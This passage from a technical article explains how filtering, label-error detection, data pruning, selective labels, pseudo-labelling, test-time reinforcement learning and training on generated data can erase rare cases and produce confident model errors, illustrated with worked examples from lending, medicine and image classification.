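A common score is an example's loss, the negative log probability the model gives its label. Early in training, a model mostly learns patterns that many examples share. Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier's training set did include a few white dogs, but the half-trained model still relied on colour. It gives a white dog a 5% chance of being a dog, so the correct label "dog" has a loss of 3.0, compared with 0.05 if the model had given it a 95% chance. A white cat mislabelled "dog" has the same loss of 3.0. A filter that deletes high-loss examples therefore removes the white dogs along with the mislabelled cat, and the white dogs were the only evidence against the colour rule.

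*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) argues that a model needs to memorise such examples. In Feldman's definition, a model memorises a label if it predicts the label after training on the example but probably would not after training on the same data without it. Feldman observes that a category such as "bird" contains many subpopulations (species, angles, backgrounds), most of them rare, so a dataset of n examples will contain many subpopulations with exactly one example each. Memorising that example improves accuracy on future cases of the same kind if the subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all cases, but gains almost nothing if it is far rarer. A learner cannot tell from a single example how common its subpopulation is, so it has to memorise both kinds of example to get close to the lowest possible error.

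Feldman also calculated how much a model's error increases when it does not fit examples that are the only ones from their subpopulation. He assumed 50,000 subpopulations, with the i-th most common having a frequency proportional to 1/i, and a training set of n = 50,000 examples. Each such example that the model fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to its expected error. These examples make up about 17% of the training set, and he estimated that a model that does not fit them is wrong about 7 percentage points more often than necessary.

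The argument does not justify keeping every mislabelled example. If a mislabelled example belongs to a common subpopulation, the other examples reveal the right label, and memorising the wrong one can do harm. Deleting a suspicious label is therefore safer when many similar examples contradict it than when there are no similar examples.

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on ImageNet. They trained 2,000 models on random 70% subsets and, for each image, compared the models trained on it with the rest. About 32% of the training images had a memorisation value of at least 0.3, meaning that training on the image raised the chance of predicting its label by at least 30 percentage points. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size. The difference is modest, perhaps because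 the memorised images included mislabelled ones as well as atypical ones.

Their stronger evidence is that accuracy on 1,462 test images, 2.9% of the total, depended heavily on particular memorised training images. For 1,298 of those test images, there was only one such training image. A cleaning method that deleted that training image would probably cause an error on the matching test image.

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that when many labels are wrong, memorising them may make a model worse. It adds that it is unclear how far some of the theoretical results apply to typical datasets.

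### How label-error detectors choose what to delete

Small-loss selection trains a model only on the examples with the lowest loss. *Co-teaching* (2018) applies it with two neural networks. Each network sets aside a fixed share of the examples, those with the highest loss, and passes the rest to its partner, which trains on them. The share set aside is called the forget rate.

Suppose that a set of 1,000 examples includes 80 that are mislabelled and 40 that are correct but rare, and that all 120 have similarly high losses. A forget rate of 10% drops 100 of these 120, on average 67 mislabelled and 33 rare. Only about 7 rare examples remain, and the network may never learn the pattern that would have lowered their loss. Networks are often unreliable on rare cases, but *Boosting Co-teaching with Compression Regularization for Label Noise* (2021) states that the network must already be reliable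 enough for low loss to indicate a correct label.

Confident Learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed into a general method, uses predictions for examples that the model has not trained on. It has four steps:

1. Split the data into several parts. For each part, train a model on the others and use it to predict label probabilities for the part left out.
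2. For each class, take the examples that carry its label and average the probability the model gives to that class. This average is the class's threshold.
3. For each example, find the classes whose probabilities reach their thresholds and take the one with the highest probability. If it differs from the given label, count the example as a likely error.
4. Use the counts to estimate how often each class is mislabelled as each other class, delete the likely errors, and train the final model on the rest, with class weights that compensate for the deletions.

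The thresholds partly protect a rare class. If the model is generally unsure about that class and sure about a common one, the common class has a high threshold, so a moderately confident prediction of the common class is not enough to flag a rare example. But a rare group inside a class has no threshold of its own. If the threshold for "cat" is 0.9 and the model gives a white dog a 95% chance of being a cat, the method flags the correct label "dog". Unique examples are especially hard because the model scores each example after training on the other parts of the data, which contain nothing similar. The method also assumes that the chance of a label error depends only on the true class, so it cannot account for a model that is systematically wrong about white animals.

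A label-error detector may flag different labels from the ones people find doubtful. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found a mismatch between the label errors that Confident Learning identified and those that people recognised.

In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) record the probability the model assigns to each example's given label after each of several training epochs. They call the mean of these probabilities confidence and their standard deviation variability. Examples with high confidence and low variability are "easy to learn", those with high variability are "ambiguous", and those with low confidence and low variability are "hard to learn". The last group often contains label errors.

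Suppose a model assigns the label of a rare example a probability of 0.1 for five epochs and 0.9 for the next five. The example's confidence is 0.5 and its variability is 0.4, so it counts as ambiguous. If the model never learns the example, the probability stays at 0.1 and the example is grouped with the hard ones, which include label errors.

Deleting hard examples can remove valuable data. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a language model on different thirds of WinoGrande, a set of common-sense puzzles, and tested it on a separately written set. Training on the hardest third gave 87.2% accuracy on the separate set, compared with 86.0% for the full data and 83.9% for the third with the highest confidence. On WinoGrande's own validation questions, the hardest third gave 77.9% and the full data 79.7%. WinoGrande's creators had checked its labels rigorously, so its hard examples probably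 included fewer labelling mistakes than those of most datasets.

### What happened when researchers deleted the suspects

In *Data Filtering Methods for Training Language Models*, Shevchenko and Bruches (2026) compared Confident Learning with Dataset Cartography on three Russian text collections. For each method, they deleted the examples it flagged, retrained the same language model and measured F1 averaged over the classes.

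| Collection and task | Training examples | Confident Learning: removed | Change in F1 | Dataset Cartography: removed | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts: which emotion | 49,123 | 3.75% | −0.0033 | 9.28% | −0.0093 |
| RuCoLA: is the sentence acceptable Russian | 8,524 | 18.38% | −0.0373 | 14.48% | −0.0197 |
| TERRa: does one sentence follow from another | 2,337 | 35.47% | +0.0134 | 10.95% | −0.0003 |

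Filtering improved the result only once, when Confident Learning removed more than a third of TERRa and F1 rose from 0.6444 to 0.6578. The test set has only about 290 items, so the gain is roughly four more correct answers, and each figure comes from a single training run. Removing the same number of TERRa examples at random lowered F1 to 0.5230, which suggests that selection by Confident Learning was much better than chance. However, nobody checked by hand how many of the deleted labels were wrong.

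RuCoLA shows how filtering can deplete a rare class. Confident Learning removed 1,567 sentences, of which 1,289 carried the minority label "unacceptable". If that class made up half of the data, the method would have deleted about 30% of it and 7% of the other class, a pass-rate ratio of 0.75. The unacceptable class is smaller than half, so the true ratio is lower. If most of the deleted labels were correct, the selection formula predicts that the trained model will be too likely to label a sentence acceptable.

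Shevchenko and Bruches point out that both methods still beat random removal on RuCoLA. But random removal takes most of its examples from the majority class, so this comparison does not test whether the deleted "unacceptable" sentences were worse than the ones that were kept. A fairer control would randomly remove as many examples from each class as the method did. According to the abstract, both methods beat random removal on all three collections, but Confident Learning scored 0.0005 below it on the forum posts.

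### Calibrating the detector first

A detector may give low trust scores to examples from a rare class because its model is badly calibrated. Models trained on unbalanced data tend to be underconfident about the minority class and overconfident about the majority. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on a dataset with 10 points in one class and 90 in the other, after flipping five labels in each class. Before calibration, the ten points with the lowest trust scores all came from the minority class. After calibration, the ten lowest-scoring points came from both classes.

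Their remedy is to calibrate the model on a separate set of labelled examples before calculating the scores. In tests on 19 datasets with four detectors, uncalibrated detectors removed minority examples faster than other examples, and calibration made the two rates about equal. Calibration also lowered the test loss of the final classifiers. A few dozen calibration examples were enough to help, and the benefit levelled off in the hundreds. Calibration examples with wrong labels helped less, but did not make results significantly worse than no calibration.

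One dataset consisted of text messages that simple keyword rules had labelled as spam or legitimate. The five messages that the uncalibrated detector rated least trustworthy were all labelled "spam", and three of them really were spam. The calibrated detector's list included two spam messages that the rules had missed.

Chibane and colleagues used minority classes to represent difficult examples in general. Calibration can correct a model's average confidence in "dog" while leaving its confidence badly wrong for white dogs, so the method offers less assurance for rare groups without their own label.

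### Pruning examples that look redundant

Developers also delete examples to save computing time, a practice called data pruning. Many pruning methods delete easy examples and keep difficult ones, because they aim to remove what the model has already learned.

*Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) introduced a difficulty score called EL2N. A developer trains a model for a few epochs, then takes the probabilities it gives each possible label for an example. The developer subtracts 1 from the probability of the example's label, squares all the values, adds them up and takes the square root. With two classes, an example whose label has a probability of 0.95 scores 0.07, and one whose label has a probability of 0.05 scores 1.34. In one test, the researchers deleted the lower-scoring half of CIFAR-10. The lowest-scoring images were typical pictures of each class from ordinary angles, while the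 highest-scoring ones were blurry, taken from odd angles or set against unexpected backgrounds. Deleting low-scoring examples therefore tends to keep rare ones, but it also keeps mislabelled ones. *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?* (2023) confirmed the findings overall, except those for a related score, GraNd, when it is calculated before training.

Another method, Dynamic Uncertainty, measures how much the probability the model gives the correct label varies during training, and deletes the examples for which it varies least. These include easy examples, which the model always gets right, but can also include examples the model always gets wrong.

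In *DRoP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024) found that this affects whole classes. They pruned CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and trained a standard image network on what was left. Dynamic Uncertainty arguably gave the best average accuracy of the methods they compared. But when it kept 10% of the images, it removed some classes entirely and pruned most heavily the classes that were hardest for the network. A model trained on no examples of a class has to assign members of that class to other classes, as with the white dog. The study measured accuracy rather than confidence, so its results do not show how many of these errors were confident.

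### How many examples each class needs

Vysogorets and colleagues explain the problem with a model that uses one number, x, to separate two equally common classes. The values of class A follow a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a spread (standard deviation) of 0.5. Those of class B have a mean of 1 and a spread of 1. The model chooses a threshold t and labels everything above it B. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, then:

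error on A = Φ((−1 − t) ÷ 0.5)

error on B = Φ((t − 1) ÷ 1)

The average error is lowest where the two curves are equally high, at t ≈ −0.17. The model then gets 4.8% of class A and 12.1% of class B wrong. The larger of the two errors is smallest when the threshold is the same number of spreads from both means. Solving (t + 1) ÷ 0.5 = 1 − t gives t = −1/3, which is 1.33 spreads from each. Both errors are then 9.1%, which raises the average only slightly, from about 8.5%.

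A model trained to minimise average error will choose −1/3 if the training data contain twice as many examples of B as of A. The extra examples of B offset the difference in height between the two curves at that point, where the curve for A is twice as high because A has half the spread. In general, the ratio of the class sizes should equal the ratio of the spreads. A developer who has 200 examples of each class and wants to keep 200 in total should keep 67 of A and 133 of B.

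The examples deleted from each class have to be chosen at random. Vysogorets and colleagues also tried a method that deletes the examples closest to each class mean. It removed more of A than of B, as required, but the threshold hardly moved because the deleted examples were far from the boundary.

Pruning the classes unequally miscalibrates the model's probabilities. Keeping a third of A and two-thirds of B doubles the learned odds of B. At x = −1/3, the true probability of B is 33%, but in the pruned data it is 50%. Because the developer knows the retention rates, the correction for undersampling can restore the true probability. However, labelling each case with the more likely class after this correction would undo the gain for B.

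Spreads are hard to measure in real data, so DRoP uses error rates instead. The developer trains a first model on all the data, measures its error on each class with held-out data, and keeps a share of each class proportional to that error. If two equally large classes have errors of 10% and 30% and the developer wants to keep half of the data, the shares are 25% and 75%. If a share exceeds 100%, the developer keeps the whole class and distributes the excess among the other classes. When Vysogorets and colleagues removed half of CIFAR-100 this way, accuracy on the worst class rose from 35.8% to 45.4%, while average accuracy fell by less than 6 points.

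### The Antarctic ozone readings

NASA's software flagged very low ozone readings over Antarctica but never deleted them, according to Richard McPeters, head of the agency's ozone processing team. A popular story about the dangers of deleting outliers claims that the software threw the readings away as errors, and that NASA's scientists found the ozone hole in their own satellite data only after a British team led by Joseph Farman had reported it in May 1985. Pukelsheim (1990), in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, traced a version of this story to a German newspaper and asked NASA about it. McPeters replied that the threshold for flagging was 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone in a column of air, because nobody had reliably measured less than that before 1983. He blamed the myth on a colleague's mistaken answer in a television interview.

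The team processed the data for October 1983 in mid-1984 and noticed a sudden increase in flags. The instrument might have failed, so they compared its readings with those of a ground station at the South Pole. The station had reported about 300 units where the satellite showed less than 180, but the station's operators had used the wrong wavelengths. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) reports that new data from the station confirmed the satellite readings in October 1984. The team submitted a conference abstract that December, five months before the British paper appeared.

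Farman remembered the episode less favourably. A reader's comment below Gavin (2017), *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, quotes an interview in which he said that the software had flagged about 70% of that October's data without anyone being told, though he agreed that NASA had not deleted the data. Bhartia and McPeters have a stake in the matter, but the abstract supports their claim that the team knew before the British paper came out.

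The popular version is right that the software was unprepared for such low values. It relied on standard ozone profiles covering 200 to 650 units and could not reliably process readings far outside that range. The team had to extend the profiles before it could map the hole, which it could do only because the readings still existed.

### Working rules

A cleaning program should mark a suspicious record, store the reason and the score, and leave the original in place. Developers can then exclude flagged records from a training run and restore them if the exclusion proves wrong. Outlier limits should follow the example of the heart-rate rule, because a limit based on past observations, like the 180 units, will flag the first cases of anything new.

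Developers should regularly check the share of records flagged in each class, source and region. Suppose a region supplies 1% of the records and its flagged share jumps from 2% to 70%. The overall share rises only from 2% to 2.7%, which is easy to miss. Developers should check any such jump against more than one independent source, since a single source can be wrong.

Developers should set a quota of examples to keep in each class before ranking examples for deletion. A ranking across the whole dataset can take most of its deletions from one class, as on RuCoLA, or remove a class entirely, as on CIFAR-100. If developers know of rare groups within a class, such as kneeling workers, those groups need quotas too. If the only aim is to save computing time, random deletion within each class is a good default.

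**People should review rare classes by hand.** A reviewer could read all 1,289 flagged "unacceptable" sentences in RuCoLA in about 21 hours, at one minute each. Reviewers should judge each example without seeing the model's suggested label. Where they can, they should correct a wrong label rather than delete the example, because deletion also loses the input. For an isolated example, a mismatch between the label and the model's prediction is weak evidence of a mistake, so the label should stay unless the reviewer finds another reason to reject it.

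## Sampling when earlier decisions determine what is recorded

In lending, criminal justice and medicine, an earlier decision often determines whether a case gets a label at all, whereas filtering and cleaning remove records that already have labels. A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. A court finds out whether a defendant would offend before trial only if a judge grants bail, and a doctor who does not order a test never sees its result. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem.

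### Outcomes that exist only for accepted cases

In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), a developer wants to estimate P(Y | X), the probability of an outcome Y for a person with features X. A model trained on the recorded outcomes instead learns P(Y | X, D = 1), the probability among people with those features for whom the earlier decision, D, allowed an outcome to be recorded.

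*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that selection in lending can depend on the input alone. This happens when a scorecard (a model that predicts default) makes every decision and later models have the same features. But loan officers sometimes overrule the scorecard because of something missing from the data, such as a court judgment against the applicant. Accepted applicants are then safer than rejected ones with identical features. In an invented example, 30% of applicants with a certain profile would default, and officers accept 80% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would default. By the selection formula, the learned odds of default are 3/7 × 3/8, so the model learns a risk of about 14%.

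Selecting cases by their inputs alone can still leave gaps in the data. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender that approved low-risk applicants, observed their repayment, retrained its scorecard and repeated this for 500 batches. For one feature, no accepted applicant had a value between −3 and 1, the range where values were most common among all applicants. The default rate among the applicants the scorecard rated safest was about 1% when measured on accepted borrowers, but 21% when measured on a sample of all applicants.

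Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have rejected. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind with their payments, compared with 39% of the 39,579 borrowers accepted in the usual way. Selection probably does not explain the whole gap. The dataset also contains 18,047 rejected applications, and even if all of those applicants had received loans and fallen that far behind, the rate for accepted and rejected applications combined would have been only 58%. The random sample must therefore come from a different mix of applicants, and Monedo's historical acceptance rate of 20% to 40% suggests that the dataset contains too many accepted applications.

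On the Monedo data, tests that left out rejected applicants typically gave a default rate for the best-rated borrowers that was off by 3.6 percentage points, a far smaller error than in the simulation. Kozodoi and colleagues reduced the error to 1.3 points by including the rejected applicants in the test. They repeatedly drew possible outcomes for these applicants from their estimated default risks and averaged the results.

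Without such estimates or other assumptions, we may learn very little from the data. If a lender accepts 10,000 of 20,000 applicants and 5% of those default, the default rate if all 20,000 had been accepted could be anywhere from 2.5% to 52.5%. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that accuracy measured on observed outcomes may be overstated, which matters because the EU's AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy from high-risk systems. They show that exact answers are possible if the decision is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same features and every kind of person has some chance of selection.

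### The pneumonia patients with asthma

An earlier decision can also change an outcome instead of hiding it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case, a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones as outpatients. One of the project's programs learned readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

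This pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. In a later talk, Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

The data recorded whether these patients survived, but not how they would have fared at home. Suppose, in an invented example, that 5% of them die in intensive care and 25% would die as outpatients, while 11% of all pneumonia patients die. A model trained on the hospital's records learns a risk of 5%, which is correct for these patients when they receive intensive care but badly wrong for the decision the model is meant to support.

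Under the project's plan, asthma would have made the model more likely to recommend treating a patient at home. Asthma was only one of many features, so a very ill patient with asthma could still have received a high risk score. But borderline patients with asthma could have lost the treatment that produced the low death rate. A test on held-out patients would not have revealed the danger, because those patients had received the same care.

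The researchers noticed the rule before it put any patient at risk. They reasoned that their neural networks, which were more accurate, had probably learned the same pattern and perhaps others that nobody could see. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. They chose logistic regression instead because, although it had also learned the asthma pattern, they could see the pattern's effect as a single weight and change it.

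Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom had died, and trained a model in which each feature's effect can be drawn as a graph. It was the most accurate of the five models they compared, and it again treated asthma as protective. It did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, possibly because those patients also get earlier or more aggressive care. An expert can remove or redraw such an effect, but the new value then comes from medical judgement, because the data contain no evidence about untreated patients.

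### Models that choose which cases get labels

In active learning, a program chooses which unlabelled examples people should label next. It usually picks those with the least confident predictions, which saves effort on easy cases but skips examples the model gets wrong with high confidence.

Suppose a collection of 10,000 animal photographs includes 100 of white dogs, and a model gives each of these a 95% probability of being a cat. Each round, people label the 500 photographs with probabilities closest to 50%. None of these show white dogs, so retraining on them provides no direct evidence against the mistake. The model may still improve if it learns from other photographs to tell dogs from cats by nose shape, but nothing in the procedure makes this likely. If 100 of the 500 photographs were chosen at random instead, the chance of including at least one white dog would be 63% in each round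 and over 99% across five rounds.

Lending has a one-sided version of this loop. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) relates it to bandit problems, in which a learner sees only the result of the action it takes. A lender that wrongly rates an applicant as safe grants the loan and learns from the default, but one that wrongly rates an applicant as risky never learns that the loan would have been repaid. In the simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, the scorecard improved as data accumulated, but the default rate among its best-rated applicants remained on average 6 percentage points higher than for a scorecard trained on everyone's outcomes. That result is evidence about lending, whereas the argument above about active learning follows from how the program chooses examples and doesn't establish how often the problem occurs.

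Recent work on selective labels has focused on testing. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes new methods for cases where the test data come from the decision system that developers hope to improve. It reports that the methods' creators tried them in a criminal-justice setting. Liu and colleagues were still preparing to apply their own methods to real data.

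### Pseudo-labels that confirm early mistakes

When labels are scarce, developers may have a model label the remaining data. They train it on the labelled examples, add the predictions whose confidence exceeds a threshold to the training set as pseudo-labels, and train again. The threshold filters out only doubtful predictions, so if the model confidently classifies a white dog as a cat, "cat" becomes the training label, and the next version is likely to be even more confident in that error.

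*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) found that simple pseudo-labelling suffers from confirmation bias because the network fits its own prediction errors. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) compared training with 2, 5, 10 and 20 labels per class and found that the problem was worse with fewer labels. Early mistakes mattered most because later training corrected wrong pseudo-labels only slightly.

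Kozodoi and colleagues tested several ways of assigning pseudo-labels to Monedo's rejected applicants. They trained a scorecard with each set of labels and used the randomly approved loans to measure the default rate among the best-rated 20% to 40%.

| Treatment of rejected applicants in training | Default rate among the best-rated |
|---|---|
| Left out | 23.9% |
| All labelled as defaults | 31.4% |
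| Labelled by a model trained on accepted applicants, with a fixed cut-off | 24.6% |
| A selected few labelled by a separate, simpler model | 22.1% |

Ordinary pseudo-labelling, in the third row, was slightly worse than ignoring the rejected applicants. The successful method, in the last row, filtered out some rejected applicants, and this step contributed most of the gain. It then used a logistic regression to label only the remaining applicants with extreme scores, and trained a different kind of model on the result. It stopped when a test that included rejected applicants showed no further improvement. Kozodoi and colleagues found that labelling a few carefully chosen applicants worked better than trying to remove the bias completely, because wrong labels cancelled out the benefit.

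Errors do not always accumulate. In *FlexSSL* (2023), self-training lost accuracy over time when labels were fairly plentiful, but improved slowly when they were scarce. Weighting pseudo-labels differently, instead of accepting or rejecting each one, prevented the decline. Much of the newest evidence on pseudo-labels comes from language models trained on labels chosen by voting among their own outputs.

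### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Reinforcement learning normally requires a source of rewards, such as a list of correct answers. *TTRL* (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which replaces that list with a majority vote among the model's own answers. The model answers the same question many times, and training rewards every response that matches the most common answer. The model then gives that answer more often, which increases the answer's share of the next vote. If the majority is wrong, training makes the model give the wrong answer more consistently.

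Taking more votes does not help when a model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The wrong answer wins a vote of 9 responses about 73% of the time, and a vote of 65 responses about 95% of the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for questions with two possible answers in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. If the probability of the right answer is at least γ below one half, the chance that m votes produce the wrong label is at least 1 − e^(−2mγ²), which approaches 1 as m grows. They add that a decisive wrong majority looks as reliable as a correct one, so identifying it generally requires outside information.

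Average accuracy can hide losses on individual problems. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems during training, with 64 responses per vote. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved from 43.9% to 52.1%. Yet its accuracy fell on 53.8% of the problems, and the researchers classified only 0.2% as newly learned. The average rose because the model became more consistent on problems it could already solve.

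Training sometimes led to a wrong answer even when most of the initial votes for a problem were correct. Among the problems that got worse or stayed wrong, the right answer initially received about 58% of the votes, but almost none by the last third of training. Wang and colleagues' formula applies to a model that stays fixed during the vote. In training, updates from one problem can change the answers to others, which may explain the difference.

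The risk depends heavily on the model. For Qwen3-4B, average accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 52.9% to 89.1%, and accuracy fell on only 0.8% of the problems. Lin and colleagues count only 0.4% of the problems as learned and attribute most such gains to "sharpening", in which a model reliably gives an answer that it previously gave only some of the time. Users would still benefit from the more reliable answers.

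Lin and colleagues track how often the majority answer changes, because frequent changes followed by a sudden calm can mean that a wrong answer has taken over. Their method reduces rewards while the vote is unstable, gives small rewards to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes, and skips many updates on problems where a previously disputed answer has become dominant. For the Llama model, this reduced the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%. The method still has no way to determine which answer is right. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder, and uses outside tools to check answers before the vote. Where a trustworthy check exists, rewards can depend on correctness instead of agreement.

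### Training on generated data

A generative model produces text, images or other data like those it learned from. If its outputs are used to train its successor, rare examples can disappear over several generations. According to *Technohybridism* (2026), Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed that indiscriminate training on generated data removes the tails of the original distribution. Researchers call this decline model collapse.

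*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of error that accumulate. A finite sample can miss rare cases, the model may be unable to represent the full distribution, and training may fail to find the best model available. Developers can add a fourth by favouring typical outputs over unusual ones.

*ForTIFAI* (2025) demonstrated the feedback loop by repeatedly fitting a bell curve to 10,000 values drawn from the previous curve. With the sampling bias set to 0.9, the variance collapsed rapidly. Finite sampling without bias would have reduced the variance by only about 1% over 100 generations, because the standard fitting method multiplies it on average by 1 − 1/n per generation, where n is the number of values sampled.

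The tails disappear well before the whole curve collapses. If each generation kept 90% of the previous generation's spread, 73% of the original spread would remain after three generations. The share of values more than three original standard deviations from the mean would fall from about 1 in 370 to 1 in 26,000. A fourth-generation model would therefore treat such values as almost impossible, even though it still reproduced ordinary cases fairly well.

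The outcome depends largely on whether the real data is replaced or kept. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) explains that theory shows replacing all the data with generated samples each round must eventually eliminate the variance, whereas adding generated samples to the existing data can keep the process stable. Researchers disagree about how much protection accumulating data this way gives. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work that found stability under certain conditions, and other work in which researchers argue that accumulation only delays collapse. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) describes findings that a small proportion of generated data does significant damage in some settings, while collapse is avoided completely in others.

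Accumulation may not be enough to protect rare cases. In an invented example, a developer starts with 10,000 real examples, of which 1% belong to a rare kind, and adds 10,000 generated examples in each of nine rounds. If the generator never produces the rare kind, its 100 real examples remain, but their share falls from 1% to 0.1%. If half of the training data in every round were fresh real examples, the share would stay at 0.5% or more. The rare kind would still be under-represented, so the developer should also check its share.

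*Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) studies training in which each round uses a fixed quota of fresh real data and the previous model generates the rest. It uses measurements from one round to estimate the probability that a rare kind of example will be lost within a given number of rounds. To keep such a quota, developers must record where each example came from, because generated text also enters datasets by accident.

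### Admitting rejected cases at random

A lender can test its beliefs about rejected applicants by accepting a few of them at random. In an invented case, a lender has rejected 10,000 applicants. A new model, trained on the repayments of accepted borrowers, predicts that 12% of them would default, and the lender considers accepting people like them. It first admits 100 at random, and 30 default. The 95% interval is

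0.30 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 100), or about 21% to 39%.

The prediction of 12% is far outside this range. If it were correct, 30 or more defaults would occur in fewer than one in 500,000 such trials. A sample of 100 loans is therefore enough to show that the model is wrong, though it is too small to give a precise default rate. Halving the width of the interval would take 400 loans.

If the lender earns $100 from each repaid loan and loses $600 on each default, the 100 trial loans lose $11,000. If the model's prediction had been right, accepting all 10,000 applicants would have earned $160,000, but at a default rate of 30% it would have lost $1.1 million.

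A simple random sample provides little information about rare groups. If 200 of the 10,000 applicants are recent immigrants, a sample of 100 will include about two of them. The lender could instead admit 25% of the recent immigrants and 1% of the other applicants, which gives about 50 and 98 loans. It must record these probabilities so that analysts can use inverse-probability weighting, which counts each loan to a recent immigrant as 4 applicants and each other loan as 100.

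The record for every case, accepted or rejected, should include the selection probability, the score, the cut-off, the model version and any employee override. Kozodoi and colleagues point out that analysts can treat selection as dependent on known features even when scorecards change over time, if the lender has documented every change. However, weighting cannot replace the random admissions, because if a kind of applicant had no chance of selection, there are no outcomes to give more weight to.

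### Where random admission is unacceptable

Random decisions can harm people who did not choose to be part of the experiment. A borrower who defaults may be left with debts and a damaged credit record, so a lender should keep random loans small. Granting bail at random could expose other people to violence. In medicine, an additional blood test may be acceptable, but it is not acceptable to withhold intensive care from patients with asthma to see how many die. Caruana said in a 2017 talk that it is unethical to collect the correct data for asthma.

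Keeping data about rejected applicants also raises privacy concerns. Kozodoi and colleagues acknowledge that their methods require lenders to store information about people who never became customers.

Other sources of evidence can sometimes replace random admission. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) followed the credit reports of rejected mortgage applicants to see whether they defaulted on other kinds of credit. This works only for people who have other credit, and someone who misses a card payment might still pay a mortgage. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) relies on similar cases often going to different judges or officers almost at random, so a person one officer rejects may resemble someone another accepted.

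That method has nothing to compare when every decision-maker agrees. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes treating the experts' agreement as the label then. This would correctly preserve the doctors' policy of giving intensive care to pneumonia patients with asthma. But in lending, it would teach the model any mistaken belief that all the loan officers share.

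## Training on an average loss when some cases are rare

Filtering, cleaning and earlier decisions cause confident errors by changing which cases reach the training set. A model can make the same kind of error even when no cases are missing, because training normally minimises the average loss over all examples, and rare cases have little effect on that average.

In an invented example, a developer has photographs of cats and dogs in equal numbers. In 99% of them the background matches the animal, with cats indoors and dogs outdoors. In the other 1% it is reversed. Nobody has filtered the photographs, and the same proportions hold wherever people use the model. Suppose the model looks only at the background and gives a probability p to the animal that the background suggests. Its average loss is

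−0.99 ln p − 0.01 ln(1 − p)

The average loss is lowest at p = 0.99, where it equals 0.056 and the loss on each indoor dog is 4.6. Reducing the model's confidence to 90% would halve the loss on each indoor dog but raise the average to 0.127, because the loss on the other 99% of photographs would increase slightly.

The model is perfectly calibrated, since 99% of the answers it gives with 99% confidence are right. But it is wrong about every indoor dog and every outdoor cat, with the same 99% confidence. Even with an unfiltered sample, testers would find high accuracy and perfect calibration unless they checked those photographs separately.

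If the developer gives the matching and reversed photographs equal total weight, the background indicates the correct animal half of the time. The best p is then 0.5, with a loss of 0.693. The model no longer makes confident errors, but it must learn to use the animal itself to tell cats from dogs.

A second feature may not be enough while training still minimises the ordinary average. Suppose the animal's shape indicates the right label in 95% of photographs of each kind. When shape and background disagree, the background is right 84% of the time, so the best model for the average would still call an indoor dog a cat. Shape would have to be right more than 99% of the time for the best model to follow it instead. If training gave both kinds equal weight, the best model would follow shape and be 95% accurate on each, but accuracy on the real mix would fall from 99% to 95%.

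### Why networks learn the easy feature first

Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real bearing on it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) cite two examples in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. Most ImageNet photographs of a tench, a kind of fish, show an angler holding it. Networks trained to recognise pneumonia relied on metal tokens that particular hospitals used in their chest X-rays.

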